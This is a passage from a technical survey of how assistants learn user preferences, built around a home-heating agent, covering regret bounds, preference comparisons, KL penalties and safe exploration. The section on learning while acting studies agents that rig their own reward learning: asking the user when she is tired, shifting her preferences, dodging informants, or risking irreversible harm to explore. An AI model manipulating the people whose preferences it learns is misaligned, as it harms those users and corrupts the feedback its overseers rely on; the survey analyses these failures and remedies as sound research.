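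However, that limit then compares the agent with what the user did, which may be far from the best she could have done. Gollapudi and colleagues consider an agent that offers two options and a user who picks anything at least as good as the better one. They show that, with enough possible options, every algorithm can lose, relative to the best option, an amount that grows either exponentially with d or in proportion to the number of rounds. The problem hardly arises with three temperatures, but a week's heating schedule has an enormous number of variants, and a user who adjusts one evening at a time may never show the agent a much better schedule.

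Corrections that make things worse are more dangerous. The ellipsoid algorithm assumes every correction is right, so one mistake can rule out the true valuation, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Cai and colleagues' method never rules out any valuation. If the user's bad choices are worse than the agent's by a total of C, they add only an amount proportional to C to the agent's total loss, provided the designer knows an upper limit on C in advance. Gupta and colleagues report that their method doesn't require knowing C.

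Other results use D, the total value the user gives up by not choosing optimally. Sakaue and colleagues bound the agent's loss relative to the user's own choices by the order of d · log T + √(D · d · log T). *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) removes log T, leaving a constant plus a term proportional to √D. The agent can lose an additional D relative to the best choices.

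None of these methods can detect a user who is consistently wrong. If she always turns the heating up to 22 degrees because she forgets about the bill, her corrections match those of someone who values 22 degrees more than she does. The agent learns that person's preferences instead of hers, and she stops correcting it.

### Helping someone with a hidden goal

An assistant can also learn by watching what the user does for herself, without making mistakes first. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models this as a hidden-goal MDP, in which the user pursues one of a known set of goals and the assistant sees her actions but not the goal. Finding the best assistant is computationally intractable in general, even with deterministic dynamics.

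The result is much better when the user can ignore unhelpful actions. Suppose she is walking to one of eight rooms and the assistant opens doors for her. It opens whichever door she is most likely to need next. If this is the wrong one, she opens the right door herself, and the assistant learns more about where she is going. The expected number of unhelpful actions is at most the entropy of the goals, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely rooms, the bound is three.

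To see why, let p be the probability of the most likely next door. The assistant is wrong with probability 1 − p, and seeing which door she uses gives at least −log₂p bits of information on average, which is always at least 1 − p. The total information can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the goal.

This limit is much smaller than 1,065, but the problem is easier because the goal comes from a short list, the user acts at every step, and a wrong guess does her almost no harm. A heating agent has to learn a list of numbers from a user who might not touch the thermostat for weeks.

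Repeated assistance games are harder because the user's preference can change every round. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version, the user sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and they share the reward. For example, a resident might press one of three buttons on coming home, and the heating agent then chooses a temperature. The buttons have no preset meanings, so the resident and the agent have to develop a code as they go.

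Assistance regret compares the total reward the human and assistant earn with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one for each of them, chosen with hindsight. With ten possible preferences, three buttons and three temperatures, there are about 1.6 million such pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward in the long run.

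The algorithms reach 63% of the best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The shortfall grows roughly as √T if the human and the assistant agree beforehand how sequences of her actions will represent the assistant's policies. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two shortfalls are about 32,000 and 1,000. The human changes her strategy rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt to it.

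Compared with learning from corrections, this guarantee has two drawbacks. An agent that meets it may still lose more than a third of the achievable reward in every round, while the total loss from learning a fixed u stays finite. The human must also follow an algorithm that computes a joint plan for both players and carries out her half, which a resident who just wants a warm house is unlikely to do.

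## Counting losses when the user only compares outcomes

A resident who can't say how much she values warmth may still know which of two evenings she liked better. The agent can heat the house differently on Monday and Tuesday, then ask which evening she preferred. Algorithms that learn from such answers have weaker guarantees than those that learn from ratings or corrections. The guarantees usually bound the total loss rather than the number of mistakes, and the bound keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

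### What one comparison is worth

Suppose one evening has three hours at 22 degrees and one at 18, and another has four hours at 20. If the user judges comfort alone and follows the Bradley-Terry model, then

P(she prefers the first) = logistic( β(3u(22) + u(18) − 4u(20)) )

With the values from the running example and a β of 5 per dollar, the first evening is worth $0.70 more and she picks it 97% of the time. Her answer is one bit of information about the difference between two sums, so the agent can't tell whether the warm hours made up for the cold one or she didn't mind the cold. This is the credit assignment problem. Ratings of the individual hours would have given the agent a separate estimate for each temperature.

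A comparison is also less precise than a number when it covers only two hours. If the user can state the difference in value between two temperatures with a standard error of $0.10, the agent needs at least 16 comparisons to estimate that difference as precisely. It needs about 38 if the true difference is $0.40, because her answers are then more predictable.

Comparing longer runs makes it easier to tell which policy the user prefers, but harder to tell by how much. Suppose from now on that the user takes the bill into account, so an hour at 20 is worth $0.10 more to her than an hour at 22. She picks the hour at 20 about 62% of the time, but picks a whole day at 20 over a whole day at 22 more than 99.99% of the time. One comparison of whole days is enough to choose between the two temperatures at today's price. The agent learns little from it about whether the day at 20 was better by $2.40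 or by $5, which it needs to know if the price changes. The 99.99% figure assumes that a given dollar difference affects her choice between days as much as her choice between hours, which is doubtful.

### Running two policies and asking which was better

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives an algorithm for an agent that knows the dynamics. The paper describes each run by a list φ of d features, such as the hours spent at each temperature, and assumes that the user scores the run as w · φ, where the weights w are unknown. Money spent can be one of the features, which lets the agent convert the other weights into dollars.

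Let φ(π) be the average features of a policy π, which the agent computes just as it computes occupancies. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent fits the weights to all the answers so far.
2. It draws a confidence set around this estimate, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. It keeps every policy that could still be the best, meaning that no other policy beats it by more than the uncertainty in the difference between them.
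4. From these, it runs the two policies whose difference is most uncertain.
5. It asks the user which outcome was better.

The uncertainty in step 4 is x = √(vᵀV⁻¹v), where v is the difference between the two policies' average features. V is the sum of vvᵀ over all earlier pairs, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. So x is large when the policies in earlier pairs rarely differed in the same way.

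Once the heating agent has ruled out 18 degrees, it compares 20 with 22, and each comparison includes an hour at 22 that costs the user $0.10. The agent needs about 65 comparisons, which cost $6.50 in total, to be 95% confident that 20 is better. After that it uses 20 degrees for both runs, so the user has no further losses and the agent gets no new information from the comparisons.

Pacchiano and colleagues' abstract gives the regret, or total value lost, as on the order of

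S · H · d · log(T/δ) · √T

- S is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector w, so it measures how strongly the user can feel. It is not the number of states.
- H is the number of steps in each run.
- d is the number of features.
- T is the number of rounds, each of which has two runs. The regret of a round is the average shortfall of its two policies.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

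The number of states and actions doesn't appear in the bound because the agent already knows where its actions lead. The loss in each round is at most Γx, where x is the uncertainty in that round and Γ measures the size of the confidence set. The √T comes from summing x over all rounds. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so the squares of x add up to about 2d · log T. For a fixed sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when x is the same in every round, which gives a total loss of at most Γ√(2dT · log T). In the 2023 version, Pacchiano and colleagues point to lower bounds of order d√T for related problems, so there is little room to improve how the bound grows with d and T.

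With S = H = 1, ten features and δ = 0.05, the formula allows an average loss of more than 1 per round until about round 16,000, even without its constants. The full theorem also contains a factor κ, equal to one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in score. In the heating example, κ is about 5 for one-hour runs but about 26 billion for 24-hour runs, because the user's answers can become almost completely predictable.

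An agent that has to learn the dynamics as well has two additional terms in its regret. With N states and A actions, they are on the order of

H^(3/2) · √(NAdTH) + HN · √(AdTH)

With three temperatures, three settings, three features and 24-hour runs, the terms for learning the dynamics come to about 4,000√T. The term for learning the preferences is 3κ√T, which is much smaller unless κ is large.

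### Drawing two guesses at random

Step 4 is hard to carry out. The 59,049 possible ten-hour heating plans make about 1.7 billion pairs. Wu and Sun (2024) note in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that standard planning methods can't search such pairs efficiently, and that the list of surviving policies can be exponentially long even in small problems.

Posterior sampling avoids the search. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the agent keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible valuations. In each round it draws two valuations at random, solves an ordinary planning problem to find the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the user which outcome was better. While the agent is uncertain, the two draws tend to differ, and so do the policies. As it learns,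 both policies converge on the best one.

The regret bound relies on an exchange between loss and information. Novoseller and colleagues show that the squared expected loss in a round, divided by the information the round provides about which policy is best, is at most NA/2. The agent can't gain more information than it lacks at the start, which is at most NH · ln A because there are A^(NH) deterministic policies. Over T steps, the loss from one of the two policies is therefore at most

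√( (NA/2) · N · ln A · T ) = N · √(AT · ln A / 2)

and the loss from both is on the order of N√(2AT · ln A).

This argument treats the other policy's distribution as fixed, but in the algorithm both distributions change as the agent learns. The bound for both policies is therefore only asymptotic, with no estimate of how long the agent must run before it applies. Novoseller and colleagues' agent also learns the dynamics. They note that if it already knew them, the bound for one policy against a fixed opponent would hold for any T. They also assume that the probability of preferring a run rises linearly with its advantage instead of following the logistic curve.

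In their simulations, the method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based algorithm and did nearly as well as one that received numerical rewards. One test was a six-state river in which a small nearby reward distracts the agent from a larger one upstream. Most versions of the method learned better there from somewhat noisy answers than from nearly error-free ones, because the nearly error-free answers made it harder for the agent to abandon the small reward.

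### Counting comparisons instead of losses

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, limit the number of comparisons it takes to find a policy within ε of the best, and ignore what the agent loses in the meantime. Their simplest algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state. It begins with the last step and works backwards. At each state it tries different actions, follows each with the best continuation found so far, and compares the resulting runs until it has identified a good action. If the best total reward is at most 1, this takes on the order of

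(H²NA / ε²) · log(N/δ)

comparisons. With 30 states, three actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 5.8 million, ignoring constants. The lower bound, NA/ε², is 9,000.

A heating agent with a good model of the house could simulate two evenings, describe them to the user and ask her to choose, so she wouldn't have to live through a bad one. But Perrault and Boutilier question how well users can judge conditions they haven't felt recently, and that concern applies here too.

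Xu and colleagues also show that comparisons of outcomes can mislead about which policy is better. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a user who compares single outcomes without error prefers the second 90% of the time. Such preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose policy A is equally likely to earn 2, 4 or 9, policy B is equally likely to earn 1, 6 or 8, and policy C is equally likely to earn 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B in five of the nine possible comparisons, and B beats C and C beats A equally often.

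To rule this out, Xu and colleagues assume that a better policy wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to its advantage in value. An agent that knows the dynamics can instead use the comparisons only to estimate u, then calculate each policy's average itself. This works if the user's errors follow a known model, so that the agent can infer the size of the differences from her answers.

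### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

So far the user has answered a question in every round. Wu and Sun's agent compares its latest policy with the previous one and often skips the question. It first draws random pairs of reward functions from its current belief and measures how much, on average, the two functions in a pair differ in the reward difference they give between the two runs. It asks only if this average exceeds a threshold. The agent also uses random draws instead of searching over pairs of policies, so it can use standard planning.

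If the threshold is T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of questions as T^(2b). The table shows only the dependence on T, with T set to a million rounds.

| Threshold | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.03 | about 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If each question counts as one unit of regret, the best threshold is close to 0.01 and the total loss grows as T^(2/3). Krueger and colleagues found the same rate for an agent that is penalized for observing its rewards. However, this rate omits very large factors. One term in Wu and Sun's regret bound is d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) times a factor that grows with κ. With ten features (d = 10) and ten steps (H = 10), the part without κ is 10¹⁴.

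*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) studies a user who labels single actions in particular states as good or bad, with some errors, rather than comparing runs. The agent first explores without any feedback, then asks about the cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most. It asks at most on the order of H · dim² questions, where H is the number of steps in a run and dim measures the complexity of the user's possible responses. For linear models, dim is roughly the number of features, d, so 24 steps and ten features give about 2,400 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be.

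Accuracy requires no extra questions because every true reward is either 0 or 1. Once the agent knows which label is more likely for an action, it knows the reward exactly. Kong and Yang assume that the probability of a "good" label always differs from one half by more than a fixed margin. A heating agent could ask whether 22 degrees is worth the extra cost over 20, but the margin would depend on that cost. At an extra cost of $0.50, the user in the running example says no 62% of the time. At $0.40 she is indifferent, so no number of answers reveals a correct label.

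*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose actions as well as questions. Its agent scores each plan by predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the long-run value. It then asks about runs that look both promising and uncertain. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, under assumptions about how smoothly rewards and dynamics vary. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded earlier than competing methods in most cases. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions. An agent that already knew the dynamics would not need the bonus for uncertainty about them.

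### Why the number of mistakes keeps growing

A limit on regret also limits mistakes. If a mistake is a round that loses more than ε, then

number of mistakes ≤ regret / ε

Suppose regret is at most 10√T and ε is 0.1. The agent can make up to 10,000 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds, 100,000 in a million rounds and a million in 100 million rounds. The maximum share of rounds with a mistake falls from 100% to 1%, but the maximum number of mistakes keeps growing. When the user gives corrections and there are ten unknown values, the centroid method makes at most about 80 mistakes at the same tolerance, however long the agent runs.

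As with noisy ratings, the difference comes from errors in the answers. A reliable correction permanently rules out some possible valuations, whereas a noisy comparison only makes some less likely.

However, dividing regret by ε exaggerates the problem. In Pacchiano and colleagues' proof, a round can lose more than ε only if its uncertainty x is above ε/Γ. The squares of x add up to about 2d · log T, so at most about 2dΓ² · log T / ε² rounds can lose that much. Since Γ² grows roughly as d · log T, the bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of log T, more slowly than √T but still without limit.

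If every policy except the best falls short by at least Δ, and Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, the number of suboptimal rounds again has a constant bound. Once the agent can detect differences of Δ, only the best policy survives step 3, so the agent can commit to it and stop comparing. By the same argument, the number of suboptimal rounds is on the order of d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms, κ and the scale of the scores. The agent has to accept a fixed probability δ of committing to the wrong policy forever. If this probability must shrink as the run gets longer, the agent needs more comparisons, and the number of suboptimal rounds again grows logarithmically.

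The gap in the heating example is $0.10 at full price, so 65 comparisons were enough. If the extra cost of 22 degrees fell from $0.50 to $0.41, the gap would be $0.01. The agent would then need about 6,150 comparisons and would lose about $61 instead of $6.50, even though each wrong choice would cost only a tenth as much. When the price changes every hour, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so the designer can't rely on a fixed Δ.

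### A known penalty that speeds up learning

One kind of known cost reduces regret from the order of √T to the order of log T. Developers of language models often train a model on a learned reward while charging it a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty helps preserve abilities that the model already has. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

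J(π) = E[R(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(a) is the unknown reward for response a and π_ref is the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A large η means a weak penalty. The agent can compute the penalty without asking anyone, so only R has to be learned.

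The best policy under this objective chooses each response with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(ηR(a)), so it doesn't always choose the response with the highest reward. Suppose the heating agent's reference policy picks 18, 20 and 22 degrees a third of the time each, their net rewards are 0, 0.20 and 0.10 dollars, and η is 10 per dollar. The best policy then picks 18 degrees 9% of the time, 20 degrees 67% and 22 degrees 24%.

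The penalty makes small errors in the estimated reward much less harmful. The table shows what happens when the agent overestimates the value of 22 degrees.

| Error in the value of 22 | Loss per hour without the penalty | Loss per hour with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | 0 | $0.004 |
| $0.12 | $0.10 | $0.017 |

With the penalty, the agent's probabilities shift gradually as the error grows, whereas without it the agent switches completely from 20 to 22 once the error exceeds $0.10. The objective is almost flat near the best policy, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are optimistic, meaning never too low, the expected loss in a round is at most η times the average squared error. The agent keeps its estimates optimistic by adding a bonus for rarely tried responses, much like UCycle's allowance.

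After t rounds, the error is typically on the order of 1/√t. Without the penalty, the loss can be as large as the error, and 1/√t sums to about 2,000 over a million rounds. The penalty makes the loss scale with the squared error instead, and 1/t sums to about 14 over the same rounds. Zhao and colleagues' full bound is on the order of η · d_R · log(N_R·T/δ), where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and d_R is a version of the eluder dimension. For tasks with H steps, they prove a similar bound with an extra factor of H², even though the agent doesn't know the dynamics.

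They assume numerical rewards. They say that their results extend readily to comparisons, using existing techniques, but don't carry out the proof.

The KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly because it rises faster and faster as the agent concentrates on one choice. An ordinary heating bill charges the same amount for an hour at 22 degrees however often the agent chooses that temperature, so the best policy still jumps from one temperature to another when the estimates cross.

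Zhao and colleagues also measure regret against the best *penalised* policy. In the heating example, that policy earns about $0.16 an hour before the penalty, compared with $0.20 for staying at 20 degrees. The $0.04 difference never counts as regret. Leaving it out is reasonable if departing from the reference policy does real harm, such as the loss of other abilities in a language model. If the penalty is only meant to speed up learning, the user really does lose $0.04 every hour, and the regret should include it.

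Weakening the penalty would reduce this hidden loss but slow learning. The hidden loss over T rounds is at most on the order of T/η, while the regret bound grows as η · log T. The two are equal when η is about √(T / log T), and their sum is then on the order of √(T · log T), so the guarantee measured against the user's own preferences is again roughly √T.

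## How learning while acting goes wrong

The bounds on mistakes and regret in the previous sections assume that the user has fixed preferences and knows them, that the agent's actions don't affect what it learns, that the agent can recover from any mistake, and that its model of the house is right. When one of these assumptions fails, an agent can stay within its bound and still serve the user badly.

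### Steering the answers

Suppose the agent asks the user how much an hour at 22 degrees tomorrow morning is worth to her. She says $0.90 if it asks at noon, but $2.00 if it asks at midnight, when she is cold and tired. With the noon answer, the agent's best option is to heat to 20, for a net reward of $0.20. With the midnight answer, it can heat to 22 for a net reward of $1.20. An agent scored by the preferences it learns will therefore ask at midnight.

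Armstrong and colleagues describe this problem formally. In their model, a learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent's score for a policy π is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The history determines both what happens to the house and which reward function is used to score the outcome. The agent can therefore raise its score either by heating the house well or by producing a history that leads to a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

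A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy has no effect on the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities. It is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, so that the history does no more than provide evidence about those facts:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

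Which property holds depends on what the agent believes before it asks.

| Belief about the user's answers | Expected answer at noon | Expected answer at midnight | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 at noon, $2.00 at midnight | $0.90 | $2.00 | Riggable |
| Each answer is $0.90 or $2.00 with equal chances, independently of the other | $1.45 | $1.45 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both answers are the same, $0.90 or $2.00 with equal chances | $1.45 | $1.45 | Uninfluenceable |

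In the second row, the agent can't raise the answer on average, but if the two answers would differ, the timing of the question still determines which one counts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments, that leads to the same best policies. But an unriggable process can still produce absurd behaviour. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and earns a reward if white wins, or plays as black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing at chess is easier than winning.

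With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a sure loss. Suppose waking the user at midnight does her $0.50 worth of harm under either valuation. The agent still wakes her, because 1.20 − 0.50 is more than 0.20. Asking at noon and then heating to 22 anyway would have been $0.50 better under both valuations. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never accepts such a loss when the process is unriggable, and that every riggable process has some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does.

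An experiment tested this on a small grid, where an agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each turn reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent could learn which career was right by walking to its mother or father and asking. The experiment compared an ordinary agent with one for which the right career was defined as whatever the mother would say.

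| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Agent tied to the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say but walks over to ask her, because only a spoken answer changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids both parents, since either would tell it to pursue the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks its father because he is closer.

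The second agent illustrates a general remedy, in which the designer defines the right reward function as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For heating, this could be the value the user would have stated at noon. The agent may still ask at midnight, but it can use the answer only as evidence about what she would have said at noon. This removes the incentive to steer the learning process but doesn't make the default a good one, since a midnight default would be just as uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance.

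Perrault and Boutilier's agent is uninfluenceable by construction, because it treats u as a hidden fact that its questions can't change. This protection depends on the agent using that model to plan its actions. If a designer instead trained an agent by trial and error on the scores it gave itself, runs with midnight questions would score highest, and training would reinforce them.

### When there is no fixed u

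A noon default assumes the noon answer is right, but perhaps neither answer is. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state changes over time, and the agent's actions can change it. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

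Suppose that a week at 22 degrees gets the user used to warmth, so that from then on an hour at 22 is worth $2.00 to her instead of $0.90. Without the agent, the thermostat would stay at 20 and her preferences wouldn't change. Her original valuation favours 20 degrees and her later one favours 22. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases, which would have these effects on the heating agent:

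| Objective | Valuation used to judge each hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at that hour | 22, if the agent runs for more than about 185 hours |
| Final reward | The one she has at the end | 22, if the agent runs for at least a week |
| Initial reward | The one she has at the start | 20 |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the agent | 20 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has at that hour, which the agent may not alter | 20 |
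| Myopic reward | Her current one, with no planning beyond the hour | 20 |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects | 20 or 22 |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them, and each must rate the policy at least as good as having no agent | 20 |

Under real-time reward, the first week at 22 costs $16.80 compared with staying at 20, and every later hour gains $1.00, so the agent makes up the loss in the next 17 hours. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible reward functions: if the long-run average reward is higher after a person changes from one to the other, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably fix the problem. A system that recommends articles and optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though it loses the reader's trust.

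Under five of the eight objectives, the house stays at 20 degrees. This seems right if a warmer house would only give the user an expensive habit. But suppose she has always kept the house cool to save money, and finds after a week at 22 that her joints no longer ache. The numbers are the same, but keeping the house at 20 would now deny her an improvement she would be glad of. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, that the mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate.

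Sticking to initial preferences can also harm a user who would come to hate what they first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that holds him to his first ambition makes him miserable indefinitely.

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another without having solved this problem. Before it changes anything, a heating agent could at least ask the user whether she would like to get used to a warmer house.

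### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Under a mistake bound, a bad decision counts once, however long its effects last. Suppose the user values having live orchids at $0.05 an hour, and they will die if the heating is off on a frosty night. The agent's model predicts their death, but she has never rated a house without orchids. An optimistic agent gives every unrated state the highest possible value, so it has a reason to let the orchids die and see how she rates the result. If it does, she loses $438 a year, but the number of suboptimal steps may rise by only one.

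An agent that doesn't know the dynamics is worse off. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 for as long as the agent repeats it, and the other leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it can't find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two possible worlds.

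Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets the advisor act and watches. The advisor can be fairly unskilled, but it must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have more than some minimum probability p of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and the advisor's behaviour. It then repeats the following steps:

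1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never does anything ruinous. If not, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and removes any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

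Let n be 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Kosoy proves that total regret is at most on the order of n^(3/4) and that the agent delegates on the order of n^(1/4) times, with a probability of failure that shrinks as n grows. If n is 10,000 hours and we ignore constant factors, the agent would delegate 10 times and lose the equivalent of 1,000 hours at the maximum reward.

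The constants in the regret bound are large, however. They include the fourth root of N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A), where A is the number of actions. For ten hypotheses, three actions and p = 0.1, this is about 74, so the bound is uninformative until n reaches about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. The theorem shows that a little help is enough in principle, but not how much a particular house would need.

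The assumption about the advisor is also strong. Kosoy (2017) called it unrealistic for people in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the result. The assumption also made the model unsuitable for its intended purpose of preventing catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid them all. That version allowed for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, but only if the advisor never enters them from an uncorrupted state.

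The result appears to apply even in environments where the agent cannot always return to earlier states. One reader objected that it seemed not to, because the proof discards unreachable states. However, these are states the agent can never reach from the start, whereas a trap is a state it can reach but not leave.

Kosoy's agent needs a finite number of states, but a real house is never in exactly the same condition twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states. Its agent compares the current state with earlier states in which a mentor chose the action it is considering. If none is similar enough, it asks the mentor what to do. The guarantee holds only if an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Unlike Kosoy's 2019 agent, this agent never observes a reward,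 which makes it closer to the heating agent.

Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2k+1)/(2k+2)) over T steps, where k is the number of features that describe a state. Over a million one-hour steps, ignoring constant factors, this is 100,000 questions for two features and about 534,000 for ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the agent has to measure perfectly how similar two states are. They also measure regret against the mentor, so the agent may do no better than a mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor.

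A heating agent with a good model needs much less help, because it can work out which actions it couldn't reverse and ask the user before taking them. A single question would save the orchids, provided the model includes them. If the model tracks only temperature, the agent will treat a frosty night as something it can undo the next morning.

### Rewards the agent can't perceive

Kosoy's delegating agent sees its reward at every step. The 2017 post describes an older setting in which only the advisor sees the reward, as in home heating. Kosoy proved a regret bound for that setting too, but only for an advisor whose most likely action is always the optimal one.

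Some rewards are impossible to learn about. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent knows these values and can always switch states, but it doesn't know which action leads to which state. The two states look identical, so no amount of experience will help it choose.

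Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on differences the agent could in principle detect. For any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of its value when the experiment began. The experiment may be costly or destroy what it measures. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them. Similarly, a heating agent that wakes the user to ask how well she is sleeping at 18 degrees interrupts the sleep it is asking about.

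The regret bound grows as n^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. This matches the worst-case rate for an agent that loses a fixed amount each time it observes its reward, a setting Kosoy identifies as a special case. The bound also grows with the cube root of the time an experiment takes, so when that time dominates, an experiment eight times as long roughly doubles the bound.

In home heating, the experiment is a question to the user, so it only works if she can perceive the difference. If dry air is slowly damaging her piano and she hasn't noticed, her answers won't reveal the damage. Similarly, a user who forgets about the heating bill doesn't correct an expensive temperature.

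### Users who are still learning

A user who has just moved into a house may not know which temperature suits her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who learns what they like by trying things. In each round, the person requests an option and a robot decides which option they get. The robot sees only the requests, not the reward the person experiences.

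A robot can easily help a user who already knows what she wants. If her requests are independent of one another and she asks for the best option most often, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most. For example, if she asks for 20 degrees in 60% of hours, 22 in 30% and 18 in 10%, the total expected loss by Chan and colleagues' formula is at most about $2.90, however long the robot runs.

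The same strategy can fail permanently if the user is still learning. Suppose she knows from her last home what 18 degrees is like and tries 20 for the first time on an evening when she has a fever. She dislikes it and goes back to requesting 18. The agent counts her requests and keeps the house at 18, so she never finds out that 20 would normally suit her better, and she loses $0.20 an hour. Her requests match those of someone who prefers 18, so the agent can't detect the problem from them alone.

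Chan and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot explore on the person's behalf. It keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise provides the most requested one. If the person most often requests whatever has been best on average so far, the average loss falls to zero. A heating agent might try each temperature for 100 of the first 10,000 hours and 1,000 of the first million. With the values in the running example, these trials would cost $30 over the first 10,000 hours. The user would also have to put up with 100 hours at 18 degrees, and she may think the thermostat is broken.

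Someone who learns well alone isn't necessarily easy to help. One simple strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", is to request the same option again after a good result and a different one after a bad result. A person who follows it alone keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. But if every result is either good or bad, a robot that knows the person is following this strategy can infer from each request exactly how the last option turned out. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

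*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer by watching a person who is still learning, without intervening. It considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss per step falls to zero, and the observer knows nothing else about how they learn. A Boltzmann learner makes random errors but chooses options more often when they estimate their value to be higher, and these estimates gradually become accurate.

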